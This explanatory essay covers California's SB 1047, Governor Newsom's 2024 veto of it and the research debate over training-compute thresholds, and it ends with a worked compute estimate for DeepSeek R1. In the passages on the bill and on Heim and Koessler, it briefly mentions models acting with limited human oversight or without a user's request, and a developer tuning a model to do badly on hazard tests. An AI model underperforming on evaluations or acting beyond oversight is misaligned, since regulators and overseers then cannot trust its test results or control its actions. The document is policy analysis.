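# Governor Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047 and his objection to regulating AI by model size

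## What was SB 1047, and which AI models would it have covered?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have required developers of very large AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon or the sabotage of a power grid. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. The Legislature passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that the bill covered models based on the computing power and money used to train them, regardless of what people used them for.

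### Training compute and thresholds

Developers train a modern AI model by running a program that repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of internal numbers, to improve its outputs. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. For a standard language model, engineers estimate the total at about six operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with one trillion weights trained on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (1 × 10^12) × (1.7 × 10^13), or roughly 10^26, operations.

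SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations measures the total computation used to train a model, not the speed of the hardware. The legal blog Inside Global Tech mistakenly gave the threshold in FLOPS, or operations per second, the unit engineers use to rate chips. The bill does use speed to define a "computing cluster", which is a set of linked machines that can reach at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster with that minimum speed would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations at full speed. Real training runs reach only part of the theoretical speed, so they would take longer.

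A foundation model is trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, so the same model can draft letters, write software or summarise medical records. Frontier models are, in general, the most capable foundation models of their time. Because these models have so many uses, lawmakers can regulate either particular uses or the models themselves. A use-based rule applies to any system used for a given purpose, such as screening job applicants, whatever the system's size. Colorado's SB 205, a May 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination, is an example. SB 1047 was a size-based rule, the kind that applies to a model because of its training compute or training cost.

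SB 1047 used a threshold, meaning a measured quantity and a cut-off value that together decide who must comply. The drafters chose compute and cost as proxies, or measurable stand-ins, for danger because a developer knows before training roughly how much compute it will buy and at what price. A legislature worried about dangerous models would presumably rather write danger into the law directly, but the bill's first duties began before training, when there was no model to test.

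An earlier draft of the bill let a developer avoid most of the duties by certifying, before training, that the model would have no hazardous capabilities. The state's Chamber of Commerce called this a "catch-22" because a developer would have to train the model to find out. In *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), its analysis of the June version, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also found the arrangement confusing. It added that exempting some models made little sense, since the bill was based on the idea that advanced models above a certain amount of compute are inherently risky. The committee's amendments removed the exemption, so the bill then covered any model above the compute threshold, even if its developer believed it was harmless.

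### The covered-model test

The final version is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the text that both houses sent to the governor. Its term for a model under regulation is "covered model". A newly trained model had to meet two conditions to count as one:

- its training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, and
- that compute cost more than $100 million at the average market price of cloud computing when training started, as the developer reasonably assessed it.

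The bill's wording required both conditions, so it would not have covered a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations for $150 million, or one trained with 2 × 10^26 operations on cheap hardware for $80 million. Many descriptions of the bill mention only the second condition, cost. Senator Scott Wiener's office, in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, described the bill as covering only the most powerful systems, "costing over $100 million to train". The working group report, which experts convened by Newsom published in June 2025, also describes the threshold as cost alone.

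The price of computing determined which condition was harder to meet. Above one dollar per 10^18 operations, it was the compute condition, and below that price, it was the cost condition. Since computing tends to get cheaper, the cost condition would probably have become the harder one over time, making the shorthand more accurate.

In June 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection knew of no model that met the bill's test. It estimated that the most advanced models at the time used roughly a tenth of the threshold compute, so the bill was aimed at the next generation. The threshold of 10^26 matched the reporting threshold in President Biden's October 2023 executive order, while the European Union had set its own at 10^25. The drafters had also narrowed the test since the spring. In the spring version, as the Senate Judiciary Committee described it in *SB 1047 (Wiener)*,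 exceeding 10^26 was only one of two ways a model could be covered.

The bill set a separate threshold for fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on additional data, usually to fit it to a particular purpose. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, created a new covered model and took on a developer's duties for it. Below that threshold, the original developer generally stayed responsible for the altered copies, which the bill called "covered model derivatives".

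The committee doubted that a developer could carry that responsibility. Leaked and not fully reliable figures put the training data of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model, at 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI's own guidance suggested that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens, some 65 million times fewer. The bill, however, set its fine-tuning threshold at nearly a third of its main threshold. The bill's final definition of derivatives lists lightly fine-tuned copies only where the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, a copy fine-tuned for less appears in neither list, though a court might well have treated it as the original covered model in a slightly different form.

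SB 1047 would have required California's Government Operations Agency to issue regulations by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, updating both the main compute threshold (10^26 operations) and the one for fine-tuning (3 × 10^25). The agency would have had to consider how much compute had gone into models that seemed reasonably likely to cause critical harm, along with any federal thresholds and the views of academics, industry and open-source developers. If it had missed the deadline, the original thresholds would have stayed in force.

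The dollar figures would have risen with inflation from 2026, but the unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* notes that the agency could not otherwise have changed them. If a model trained for $20 million had turned out to be dangerous in 2028, the law would not have covered it even if the agency had cut the compute threshold a hundredfold, because the model would have cost too little to train. The committee anticipated this problem, writing that the Legislature might have to pass a new law if the price of a 10^26-operation training run fell below $100 million and such models proved broadly capable of critical harm.

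### What counted as critical harm

The duties all aimed at preventing "critical harm", which the bill defined by listing four kinds:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
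- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model acting with limited human oversight, where the conduct would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person had done it;
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The covered model, or a derivative of it, had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. Information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count, so a chatbot that repeated a chemistry textbook would not have put its developer in breach. Harm from a larger software system also did not count if the model had made no material contribution. The bill did not specify a number for "mass casualties". It listed only a few harms, all severe, so a biased hiring tool or a faulty diagnosis would not have qualified, even if the system behind it were a covered model.

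### What developers had to do

Had the bill become law, a developer's obligations would have started before a model's first training run. The developer would have had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by well-resourced attackers such as foreign intelligence services. It would also have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, stopping the training, the model, and every derivative under its control. The shutdown requirement did not cover copies that other people had downloaded and were running themselves. Earlier wording on this point had alarmed open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use and change.

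The bill centred on a written safety and security protocol. Each developer would have had to set out its safeguards, how it would test for unreasonable risk of critical harm, and when it would shut the model down. The developer could choose the tests and safeguards, but the protocol had to be objective and detailed enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. The developer would also have had to publish a redacted copy and give the state's Attorney General the full version on request.

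Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. Release would have been illegal if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. The bill generally required developers to take "reasonable care", a familiar standard from negligence law. The June version had instead required "reasonable assurance" that no such risk existed. A court would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with the protocols of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

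The bill would also have required each developer, from 1 January 2026, to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the audit report. A chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. Developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents to the Attorney General, such as the theft of a model's weights or a model acting without a user's request. Companies renting out large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer buying enough compute to train a covered model.

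The bill also protected whistleblowers. An employee of a covered developer could report an unreasonable risk of critical harm from an AI model of any size, "including a model that is not a covered model".

SB 1047 would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models within the Government Operations Agency. The governor would have appointed five members: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Legislative leaders would have chosen the other four. The board would have approved the agency's regulations and guidance, including the yearly updates to the compute thresholds. It would not have licensed models, and developers would not have needed a permit to train them.

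The Attorney General would have enforced SB 1047 through lawsuits. If a violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model at the $100 million threshold, those maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also have sought damages and court orders.

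### Supporters, opponents and the votes

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, backed it because they thought the risks severe enough to need binding law. Wiener argued that the bill put into law what the largest companies had already promised voluntarily. Fortune (2024) reported that Anthropic, a leading AI developer, became more supportive after Wiener adopted several of its amendments, and listed OpenAI, the start-up incubator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz among the critics. A coalition of business groups opposed the bill to the end. Its main reason, according to the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), was that AI needed a national approach and that state laws would fragment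 the rules. The chamber had also complained that developers could be liable for downstream uses they could not control, which would discourage them from releasing models openly. Wiener replied that Congress had been slow to regulate technology and that the cost thresholds spared most start-ups.

FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a copy of the official record of actions, gives the bill's legislative history. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024, and the Senate passed it on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed an amended version on 28 August by 48 to 16, with 15 members not voting. The Senate accepted the amendments the next day by 30 to 9. A press release from Wiener's office gives 29 to 9, but the action history is more reliable because it cites a page of the Senate's journal. The bill went to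 Newsom on 9 September, and he vetoed it twenty days later. An override requires two thirds of each house, which in the 80-seat Assembly means 54 votes, six more than the bill had received there. The record ends on the day of the veto, with the Senate's consideration of it still pending.

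## What does the veto message argue about model size?

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, the short letter that returned the bill to the State Senate, Newsom (2024) agreed that AI might cause a catastrophe and that California should act before one happened. He objected that the bill would have required precautions only from the developers of large and expensive models. He thought the state should look at the risks a system actually poses.

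### The argument, step by step

Newsom described the debate over SB 1047 as a choice between two ways of deciding which AI to regulate. A law could set a threshold based on what a model cost and how much computation went into it. Alternatively, the state could evaluate "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". He made five claims against the bill's approach:

- Smaller, specialised models may turn out to be as dangerous as the models the bill covered, or more so.
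- A law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security".
- The bill ignored whether a system works in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data.
- It imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" if a large system carried them out.
- It did not rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

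Newsom hedged some of these claims, writing that small models "may emerge" as dangerous and that the bill "could give" a false impression of safety. He named no small model that had already become dangerous. He did not hedge his claims about settings and functions, which readers can check against the bill's text.

In this part of the letter, Newsom devotes half a sentence to harm to innovation, a main theme of the campaign against the bill. He had given it much more weight earlier that month at Dreamforce, a technology conference in San Francisco, where he said the bill could have "a chilling effect on the industry", according to KQED's *Newsom Vetoes Bill to Create First-in-Nation AI Safety Measures*.

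### Two complaints that call for different laws

The letter makes two objections to regulating AI by size without distinguishing them. The first is that a small model might cause the same catastrophes as a large one. The second is that AI of any size can do other kinds of harm when people rely on it for important decisions or give it private information.

Suppose a company spends $5 million training a model on genetic sequences, and a customer uses it to make a virus deadlier. SB 1047 was meant to prevent this harm, but it would not have covered this model because training it cost too little. The remedy is to extend the bill's duties, such as testing for dangerous abilities and protecting the model from theft, to more developers. A legislature could do that by lowering the threshold or replacing it with a test of what a model can do. A rule about how people may use the model would achieve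 little, since someone building a biological weapon is already breaking the law.

Suppose a health insurer's software rejects claims for treatment that some patients need. Lowering SB 1047's threshold to zero would not help them, because the bill's duties concerned only critical harms. They need a rule for insurers, such as SB 1120, which Newsom signed in the same month as the veto. It requires AI tools that review claims to consider each patient's medical history and forbids them to replace the judgement of health care providers. *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), a press release from the Office of the Governor of California on the day of the veto, lists SB 1120 among 17 recently signed AI bills.

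The law firm Linklaters summarised the letter as making two separate objections, one about specialised models that fall below the thresholds and another about uniform standards for high-risk and low-risk uses. Other readers merged them. The reporters Ben Fritz and Preetika Rana explained that smaller models sometimes handle critical decisions involving sensitive data, and gave electrical grids and medical records as examples. SB 1047 did not address privacy harms such as a leak of medical records, but an attack on a grid could be one of the catastrophes it listed.

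The grid example also shows that the complaints can overlap, since a small model that helps run a power network could contribute to a disaster. A use-based rule might work well there, because the grid operator is a known company that would probably comply. Such rules are much weaker against criminals whom the state cannot identify before they misuse a model.

### What Newsom conceded

Newsom agreed with Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, that California could not wait for "a major catastrophe" before protecting the public. He called for safety protocols, "proactive guardrails", and severe, enforceable consequences for bad actors. He disagreed that there was no problem to solve, or that California had no role where national security was involved. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

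That last concession undercut the business coalition's main argument against the bill, which was that AI needed national rules. Dean Ball, a policy writer who supported the veto, quoted the concessions in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?* to correct the impression that Newsom had given up on regulating AI.

The concessions also narrow the possible grounds for the veto. SB 1047 centred on a written safety protocol, and Newsom had just said that safety protocols were necessary. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill and answered the letter line by line in his newsletter, thezvi, found it hard to reconcile that statement with the veto. The two are consistent only if Newsom accepted the bill's main tool but objected to which developers it covered, what it would cost, or the evidence behind it.

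### Wiener's charge of inconsistency

On the day of the veto, Senator Scott Wiener complained in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, that Newsom had faulted the bill because it "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far" and had called the risks urgent while asking for caution.

The first pair of criticisms is less contradictory than Wiener made it sound, because a rule based on a proxy can be both too narrow and too broad. A minimum driving age, for example, keeps some careful teenagers off the road and lets some reckless adults drive. If training compute and cost are poor proxies for danger, a law based on them could easily exempt a dangerous small model and burden a harmless large one.

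If model size is a poor proxy for risk, that is a reason to look for a better one, but Newsom did not propose one in the letter. He wanted the state to evaluate "actual risks" but did not say how it would measure them, who would do so, or which models they would examine.

### Thresholds and actual risks

SB 1047 combined the two approaches that Newsom presented as alternatives. Its threshold determined which developers had to evaluate their models, and the evaluation then determined whether they could release them. Any system for evaluating risk needs some rule for choosing which models to evaluate, since California could not realistically examine every model, including those that students train on laptops.

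Three months before the veto, while the Legislature was still amending the bill, Wiener (2024) wrote in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that the threshold of 10^26 operations was a clear way to exclude models that, on current evidence, could not cause critical harm. He said that developers had already tested the models then on the market for highly hazardous abilities, and that none of those models had reached the threshold. The threshold therefore separated models that people knew something about from larger ones that nobody had yet built, and justifying it did not require claiming that every larger model would be dangerous.

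Newsom's point still has some force against the final bill. The Assembly had removed an earlier exemption for models that their developers could certify as harmless. Test results would have affected whether a developer could release a covered model, but not whether the model was covered. A developer whose large model passed every safety test would still have needed a protocol, a yearly audit and the ability to shut the model down, while a cheap model that failed the same tests would have stayed outside the bill.

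The duties were first based on model size because they had to be set before training, but this does not explain why they had to continue, largely unchanged, after a model had proved harmless.

### Small models and the false sense of security

A law that covers large models but misses equally dangerous small ones still makes people safer than no law, provided it does some good where it applies. The obvious response to the gap is to extend the law. Michael Cohen argued in a post that Mowshowitz quoted that California could start with rules for bigger models and amend them later to cover more. He added that Newsom could have told Wiener's office at any time that the bill did not go far enough.

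Wiener had the same complaint. He said in a statement that he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms while there was still time to change the bill. He also said the governor's office had not engaged with his office while the bill was in the Legislature, according to KQED's *California Blinks*.

Newsom needed to show that a partial law would itself do harm for the gap to justify a veto. His main argument is that the law would create a false sense of security. He does not explain how this would cause harm, but presumably voters and lawmakers would see a famous AI safety law pass, conclude that the problem was under control, and stop pressing for rules on the models it left out. Those models would then go unregulated for longer than if the bill had failed.

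SB 1047 could have reassured people without protecting them, as Newsom feared. Legislators have limited time, and a law called the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act might well sound more complete than it was. Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of the AI industry, told KQED that amendments had weakened the bill and that its value was mainly symbolic. If he was right, Newsom's worry becomes more plausible, since a symbolic law is the kind most likely to give false reassurance. Marcus still did not welcome the veto, because he thought technology companies would conclude that nobody would make them clean up after themselves.

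Newsom offered no evidence that the bill would falsely reassure voters or lawmakers, and the same worry applies to his own record. His press release called the 17 bills he had signed the most comprehensive package of AI legislation in the nation. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog objected that someone who had missed the news might read the release and "think the future is safe". Seventeen narrow bills could reassure people at least as much as one bill on catastrophic harm.

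Many of the replies questioned whether Newsom believed this argument. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and supported the bill, doubted that anyone thought SB 1047 should fail because it spared small models. Its opponents had feared that it would reach small developers, and its supporters had readily promised that it would not. Wiener's July letter supports this account. He told the two investment firms that he had added the $100 million condition partly to avoid covering start-ups by accident. Even Techdirt's *Gavin Newsom Vetoes Terrible AI Bill 1047, But Brace For Something Worse*, which opposed the bill, treated the false-security passage as public relations.

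These suspicions concern Newsom's motives, and an insincere argument can still be sound. But the history of the $100 million condition also shows that leaving out small models was a deliberate choice that had a benefit. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Mowshowitz also quoted, said there were very good reasons to treat the most expensive models differently, among them keeping it easy for start-ups to enter the market. Anyone who wants to cover small models has to accept making entry harder for start-ups or find a way to avoid it. Newsom, who was also worried about innovation, did neither in the letter.

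Supporters could also say that the bill would have protected people from some specialised products indirectly. An August article in the Los Angeles Times (2024) said that start-ups build such products on top of foundation models, so safety standards for the underlying model carry over to them. Wiener wrote in his July letter that people harmed by any model, large or small, could already sue its developer under ordinary liability law. Neither reply fully answers the objection about small models. A company can train a specialised model from scratch, as in the example of the virus, rather than build on a foundation model. A lawsuit comes after the harm, and Newsom had agreed with Wiener that waiting for a catastrophe was unacceptable.

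### High-risk settings, critical decisions and sensitive data

Newsom was largely right that SB 1047 did not consider how people used a system. Neither of its two conditions for a covered model mentioned use. Its list of critical harms referred to one sensitive setting, critical infrastructure, but not to hiring, lending, medical decisions or personal data.

That omission would be a serious fault in a law meant to cover all of AI, but SB 1047 was not such a law, and it would not have stopped California from regulating particular uses separately. Other states were already doing so. Carnegie Endowment (2024), a policy research institute, noted that more than a dozen states had passed comprehensive privacy laws since 2018, many with extra duties for companies that use automated decision-making. Utah required generative AI systems to disclose that they were not human, and Colorado had its law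 on algorithmic discrimination.

Besides the rule for health insurers, Newsom signed two other bills that deal with sensitive data, which he said SB 1047 ignored. AB 3030 requires certain health care providers to tell patients when generative AI has written messages about their clinical information. AB 1008 made clear that California's privacy law can apply to personal information held in AI systems.

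California law still had gaps. KQED reported that a bill to ban discrimination by AI tools in employment decisions had died in the Legislature the month before the veto. Signing SB 1047 would not have closed that gap.

A better argument for Newsom's position is that laws should regulate finished products, not models. Timothy Lee, a technology journalist, made this argument in Understanding AI's *Governor Newsom vetoed California's most controversial AI safety bill* (2024). He asked readers to imagine a legislator in 1984 who requires chip makers to show that their chips will not cause serious harm. Chip makers could not sensibly do this, because the same image sensor can go into an ordinary smartphone or a hidden camera, and the danger depends on the whole device. Lee thought AI models were similar. A regulator judging a product built on a model would want to know whether the product can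 act in the physical world, who will buy it, and whether a person checks its decisions. The model's developer often cannot know any of this.

On this view, a use-based rule does more than add to SB 1047, because it puts responsibility on the company that has the relevant facts. Lee's argument works well for the complaint about sensitive uses, since an insurer knows far more about how it handles claims than a model developer does.

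Regulating only the final use of a model works less well for the catastrophes that SB 1047 addressed. Alexander imagined Meta releasing a model and al-Qaeda fine-tuning it for terrorism. Such a law would have to regulate al-Qaeda, which is unlikely to obey it. One of Lee's readers pointed out that once a developer has published a model's weights, others can copy, alter and hide them, and that thieves may steal weights a company tries to keep private. By the time a harmful product appears, the state may have no way to withdraw the model behind it.

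So the disagreement depends on how much a person must add to a model before it becomes dangerous. If they must add a great deal, as with a chip, the maker of the final product is the right target. But if a few days of fine-tuning or a cleverly worded request is enough, the developer may be the last party that can prevent the harm and that the law can realistically reach.

Use-based rules also have a drawback that Newsom does not mention in his letter. Ball opposed SB 1047, but he feared that rules for "high stakes" uses would spread across most of the economy. He argued that American policymakers define such terms very broadly, and that "critical infrastructure" already includes casinos and ballparks. He described California rules that required companies seeking state contracts to document all their uses of generative AI. A governor who wanted to spare basic functions from regulation might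 find that a use-based law covered more of them than SB 1047 would have.

### Even the most basic functions

Newsom wrote that the bill would apply "stringent standards" to basic functions whenever a large system performed them. Taken literally, this misdescribes the bill, which, as Mowshowitz put it, regulated whether a model was safe to release, not the functions it performed. Its duties fell on developers and concerned whether a model could cause or materially enable critical harm. A shop that used a covered model to answer customers' questions would have had no duties under the bill, and the developer would not have had to show that the model answered those questions well.

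A more generous reading is that compliance costs would have reached ordinary users indirectly. A company that spent $150 million and more than 10^26 operations on a model intended only for translation would have had to write a safety protocol, hire an auditor and prepare for a full shutdown, just as it would for a model designed to do advanced biology. It might have passed the expense on to its customers. If the company had concluded that the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, it could not have released it even for translation.

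Open models make the point stronger. In August, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, sent Wiener a letter, which the committee's Democrats published. She argued that small companies have access to advanced AI because larger ones give their models away. The bill would make the original developer liable when others misused a model, so she expected developers to stop giving models away. A small business that relied on a free model for everyday work would then lose it, even though its own use was harmless. Lee noted that Newsom had voiced the same fear about the open-source community a few days before the veto.

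Wiener rejected such predictions in his July letter. He denied that the bill would effectively ban open-source releases and pointed out that the shutdown duty did not apply to copies outside the developer's control. That exemption addresses the concern about shutdown but only partly addresses the one about liability, since a developer would still have had to take reasonable care over what others might do with its model. The dispute was about how cautious companies would become, which nobody could observe because the bill never took effect.

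The translation example also shows why developers of general-purpose models have a weaker claim to an exemption. A company may market a model for simple tasks, but that offers little protection if the model can also help someone attack a power grid. The duties depended on what the model could do because its users would decide how to use it.

### The missing trajectory analysis

Newsom did not define "empirical trajectory analysis" in the letter, but the press release gives a better idea of what he meant. It announced that a group of experts would help the state develop a scientific analysis of frontier models, their capabilities and their risks. The word "trajectory" suggests that the analysis would cover future capabilities as well as current ones.

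Wiener found the criticism insulting. He said that some of the world's leading AI experts had helped write the bill, and that any suggestion that it lacked a basis in evidence was "patently absurd". This reply is weak because the experts' reputations do not show what evidence they used. He made a better argument in his July letter, where he cited the hazard tests on existing models. The yearly updates to the compute threshold also meet part of Newsom's demand that regulation keep pace with technology, though they leave the cost condition unchanged.

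Opponents had been asking for evidence throughout the debate, according to the blog Strange Loop Canon. Lofgren objected in her letter that SB 1047 focused on hypothetical risks when it should have addressed demonstrable ones. Newsom used similar language when he praised the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body, for developing guidance against "demonstrable risks to public safety". He also mentioned his own agencies' studies of threats to critical infrastructure. In *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047 Could Lead to Safer AI Policies* (2024), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, welcomed the veto as a cautious step that could lead to more pragmatic policies grounded in research.

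This caution is reasonable, because a law passed too early may require the wrong tests, and companies could spend money on precautions that later prove useless. But a demand for demonstrated harm is hard to reconcile with Newsom's promise not to wait for a catastrophe. The bill covered models that did not yet exist, so no one could have direct evidence about them. A study of trends could ease the conflict by letting the state act on forecasts before anyone was harmed. Such a study would look mainly at the most capable models, as the press release said. Newsom was therefore asking for research on roughly the same group of models that he had criticised SB 1047 for singling out.

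Newsom also wanted empirical evidence before imposing duties on the largest developers, but he gave none for his claim that small, specialised models may be equally dangerous. A defender could say that imposing a duty requires more proof than doubting one, which would be fair in most areas of law. That defence is harder to make for Newsom because he had already accepted that the danger was real and that the state had to act before it could be sure.

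## How well does a model's size predict how dangerous it is?

Earlier in 2024, researchers had argued over how well training compute predicts danger, a question that Newsom's claim about small models touched on. Both sides accepted that compute is at best a rough proxy. They disagreed about how fast the link was weakening and whether regulators had anything better to use.

### The case for training compute

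Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, gave the fullest early defence of the link between compute and danger, which they describe as a chain. A model trained with more compute has a lower loss, which means it makes smaller errors when predicting, say, the next word of a text. This relationship is regular enough that researchers call it a scaling law. A model with a lower loss tends to be better at practical tasks such as writing software. A more capable model can do more damage if misused, and more people will rely on it, so its failures matter more.

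Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk" because it predicts both a model's abilities and its danger imperfectly. Loss falls smoothly as compute rises, but abilities sometimes appear in jumps, and larger models have done worse than smaller ones on a few tasks. The danger also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it, whether it helps defenders as much as attackers, and how well institutions cope with an attack.

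They still prefer compute as a starting point because the more accurate measures are hard to use. Tests for dangerous abilities can't be run until the model exists. Even then, small changes in the wording of a question can change the result, and a developer could tune the model to do badly on the test. Compute is much easier to measure, and developers can estimate it before training starts.

Outsiders can also check a model's training compute. An Nvidia A100, a common training chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its top speed, so 10^26 operations would take more than half a million A100s a week. A cloud company that knows how many chips a customer rented, and for how long, can calculate an upper limit on the customer's training compute without seeing the model or its data.

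A compute threshold is also hard to game, because a developer who wants to stay below it has to train with less compute, which produces a weaker model if the methods stay the same.

The amount of compute also roughly tracks the developer's wealth, so a threshold can spare small companies. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million at optimistic rental prices. If they were right, $100 million would have bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations in 2024, so SB 1047's $100 million condition was already harder to meet than its condition of 10^26 operations.

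Heim and Koessler thought a compute threshold should be an "initial filter" that selects models for closer examination, and that test results should then decide which precautions a developer has to keep. The European Union's AI Act partly follows this design. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but lets the developer show otherwise and drop the extra duties.

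After the Assembly removed its exemption for harmless models, SB 1047 had no such way to release a model from its duties. The best-known defence of compute thresholds therefore supports the bill's way of choosing which models to examine, but it also supports Newsom's view that a model proved harmless should not carry the same duties indefinitely.

### The case against

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". At the time, she headed Cohere For AI, the research arm of Cohere, a company that builds language models. Cohere summarized her argument for policymakers in *The Limits of Thresholds*.

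Her most striking evidence is that small models keep outperforming large ones. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models, the best score among models with up to 13 billion weights rose from about 39 percent to 77 percent in two years. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion weights, easily beat Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion.

These comparisons count weights, which are only one factor in training compute. A small model trained on a lot of text can use as much compute as a larger model trained on less. Hooker also often compared newer models with older ones. Her figures show that developers get more ability from the same resources every year. They don't show whether, among models built at the same time with the same methods, the one trained with the most compute is still usually the most capable.

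Even so, steady progress of this kind is a serious problem for a law with a fixed compute threshold. Hooker lists several causes of this progress. Cleaner training data reduces the compute a developer needs. A new architecture, meaning a new way of arranging a model's internal calculations, can change the relationship between compute and ability altogether. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one, which takes much less compute than training the small model entirely on raw text.

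A developer can also use more computation when people run the finished model, by letting it work through a problem in many steps or by generating several answers and choosing among them. Hooker cites estimates that improvements made after the main training run can be worth as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute. Few of these improvements add much to the total that a threshold measures. The total also doesn't reflect safety training, so two models with the same compute count as equally risky even if only one has learned to refuse dangerous requests.

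Hooker also complained that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 rather than another number. This is close to Newsom's objection that SB 1047 lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis". According to Hooker, such an analysis would have to forecast which dangerous abilities appear at which scale, and she doubted that anyone could do this. Scaling laws predict loss fairly well, but researchers have a poor record of predicting particular abilities.

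She suggested a moving threshold that would cover the top 5 to 10 percent of models each year, ranked on an index of several measures. The threshold would keep up with the technology, but it would cover the same share of models even in a year when none was dangerous. Developers also could not be sure before training whether a model would rank high enough, so the threshold would suit audits of finished models better than duties that begin before training.

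Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's paper lacked nuance about what thresholds are for. They expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, giving regulators time to adjust. They also thought that improvements after the main training run were unlikely to let a model match others trained with orders of magnitude more compute, but suggested that regulators could leave a safety margin of about a factor of ten.

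### A worked example: DeepSeek R1

These expectations could be tested within months. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a model called V3 in December 2024. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a version of V3 that it had trained to reason through problems in writing before answering. V3 is a "mixture of experts", a model that uses only some of its weights at a time. According to the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion weights, of which about 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens.

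At six operations per active weight per token, the main training run took about:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

That is about a thirtieth of SB 1047's threshold. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, made the same calculation in *What went into training DeepSeek R1* and then estimated how much computation it took to turn V3 into R1. DeepSeek did this mainly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training program strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Epoch put the first round at about 6 × 10^23 operations, though it thought the true figure might be half that. Even with a second round of the same size, the total including V3 is about 4.5 × 10^24, less than a twentieth of the threshold.

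Some people doubted DeepSeek's figures, so the model is a good test of whether outsiders can check a compute total. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours for the main run. At 1.5 × 10^15 operations per second per chip, the peak speed Epoch AI assumed, the chips could have performed at most 1.4 × 10^25 operations in that time. To reach 3.3 × 10^24, they would have needed to run at only about 23 percent of full speed, a rate Epoch found unimpressive but believable for a model of this type. The chip-hours and the compute total both came from DeepSeek, so the check shows only that its account is consistent. A regulator would want the chip-hours from whoever owned the machines.

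The counting method could also matter, because Hooker had warned that existing rules did not say how to treat mixtures of experts. If a regulator counted all 671 billion weights for every token, V3's total would rise to about 6 × 10^25, over the European threshold but still under California's. SB 1047 referred to the computing power used in training, so the lower figure, which counts only operations the chips performed, seems the natural reading.

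R1 would also have fallen far short of the cost condition. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, and Epoch AI estimated that R1 added about $1 million. These figures leave out salaries and earlier experiments, but SB 1047 counted only the cost of the compute used for training.

For that money, DeepSeek got a model close to the best in the world. DeepSeek published results on 11 tests for both R1 and o1, OpenAI's leading reasoning model, and o1 scored higher on six. Epoch suspected that o1 was still somewhat better overall, because companies tend to publish flattering scores. It also noted that Meta's Llama 3 70B used about twice as much compute as V3 and did significantly worse.

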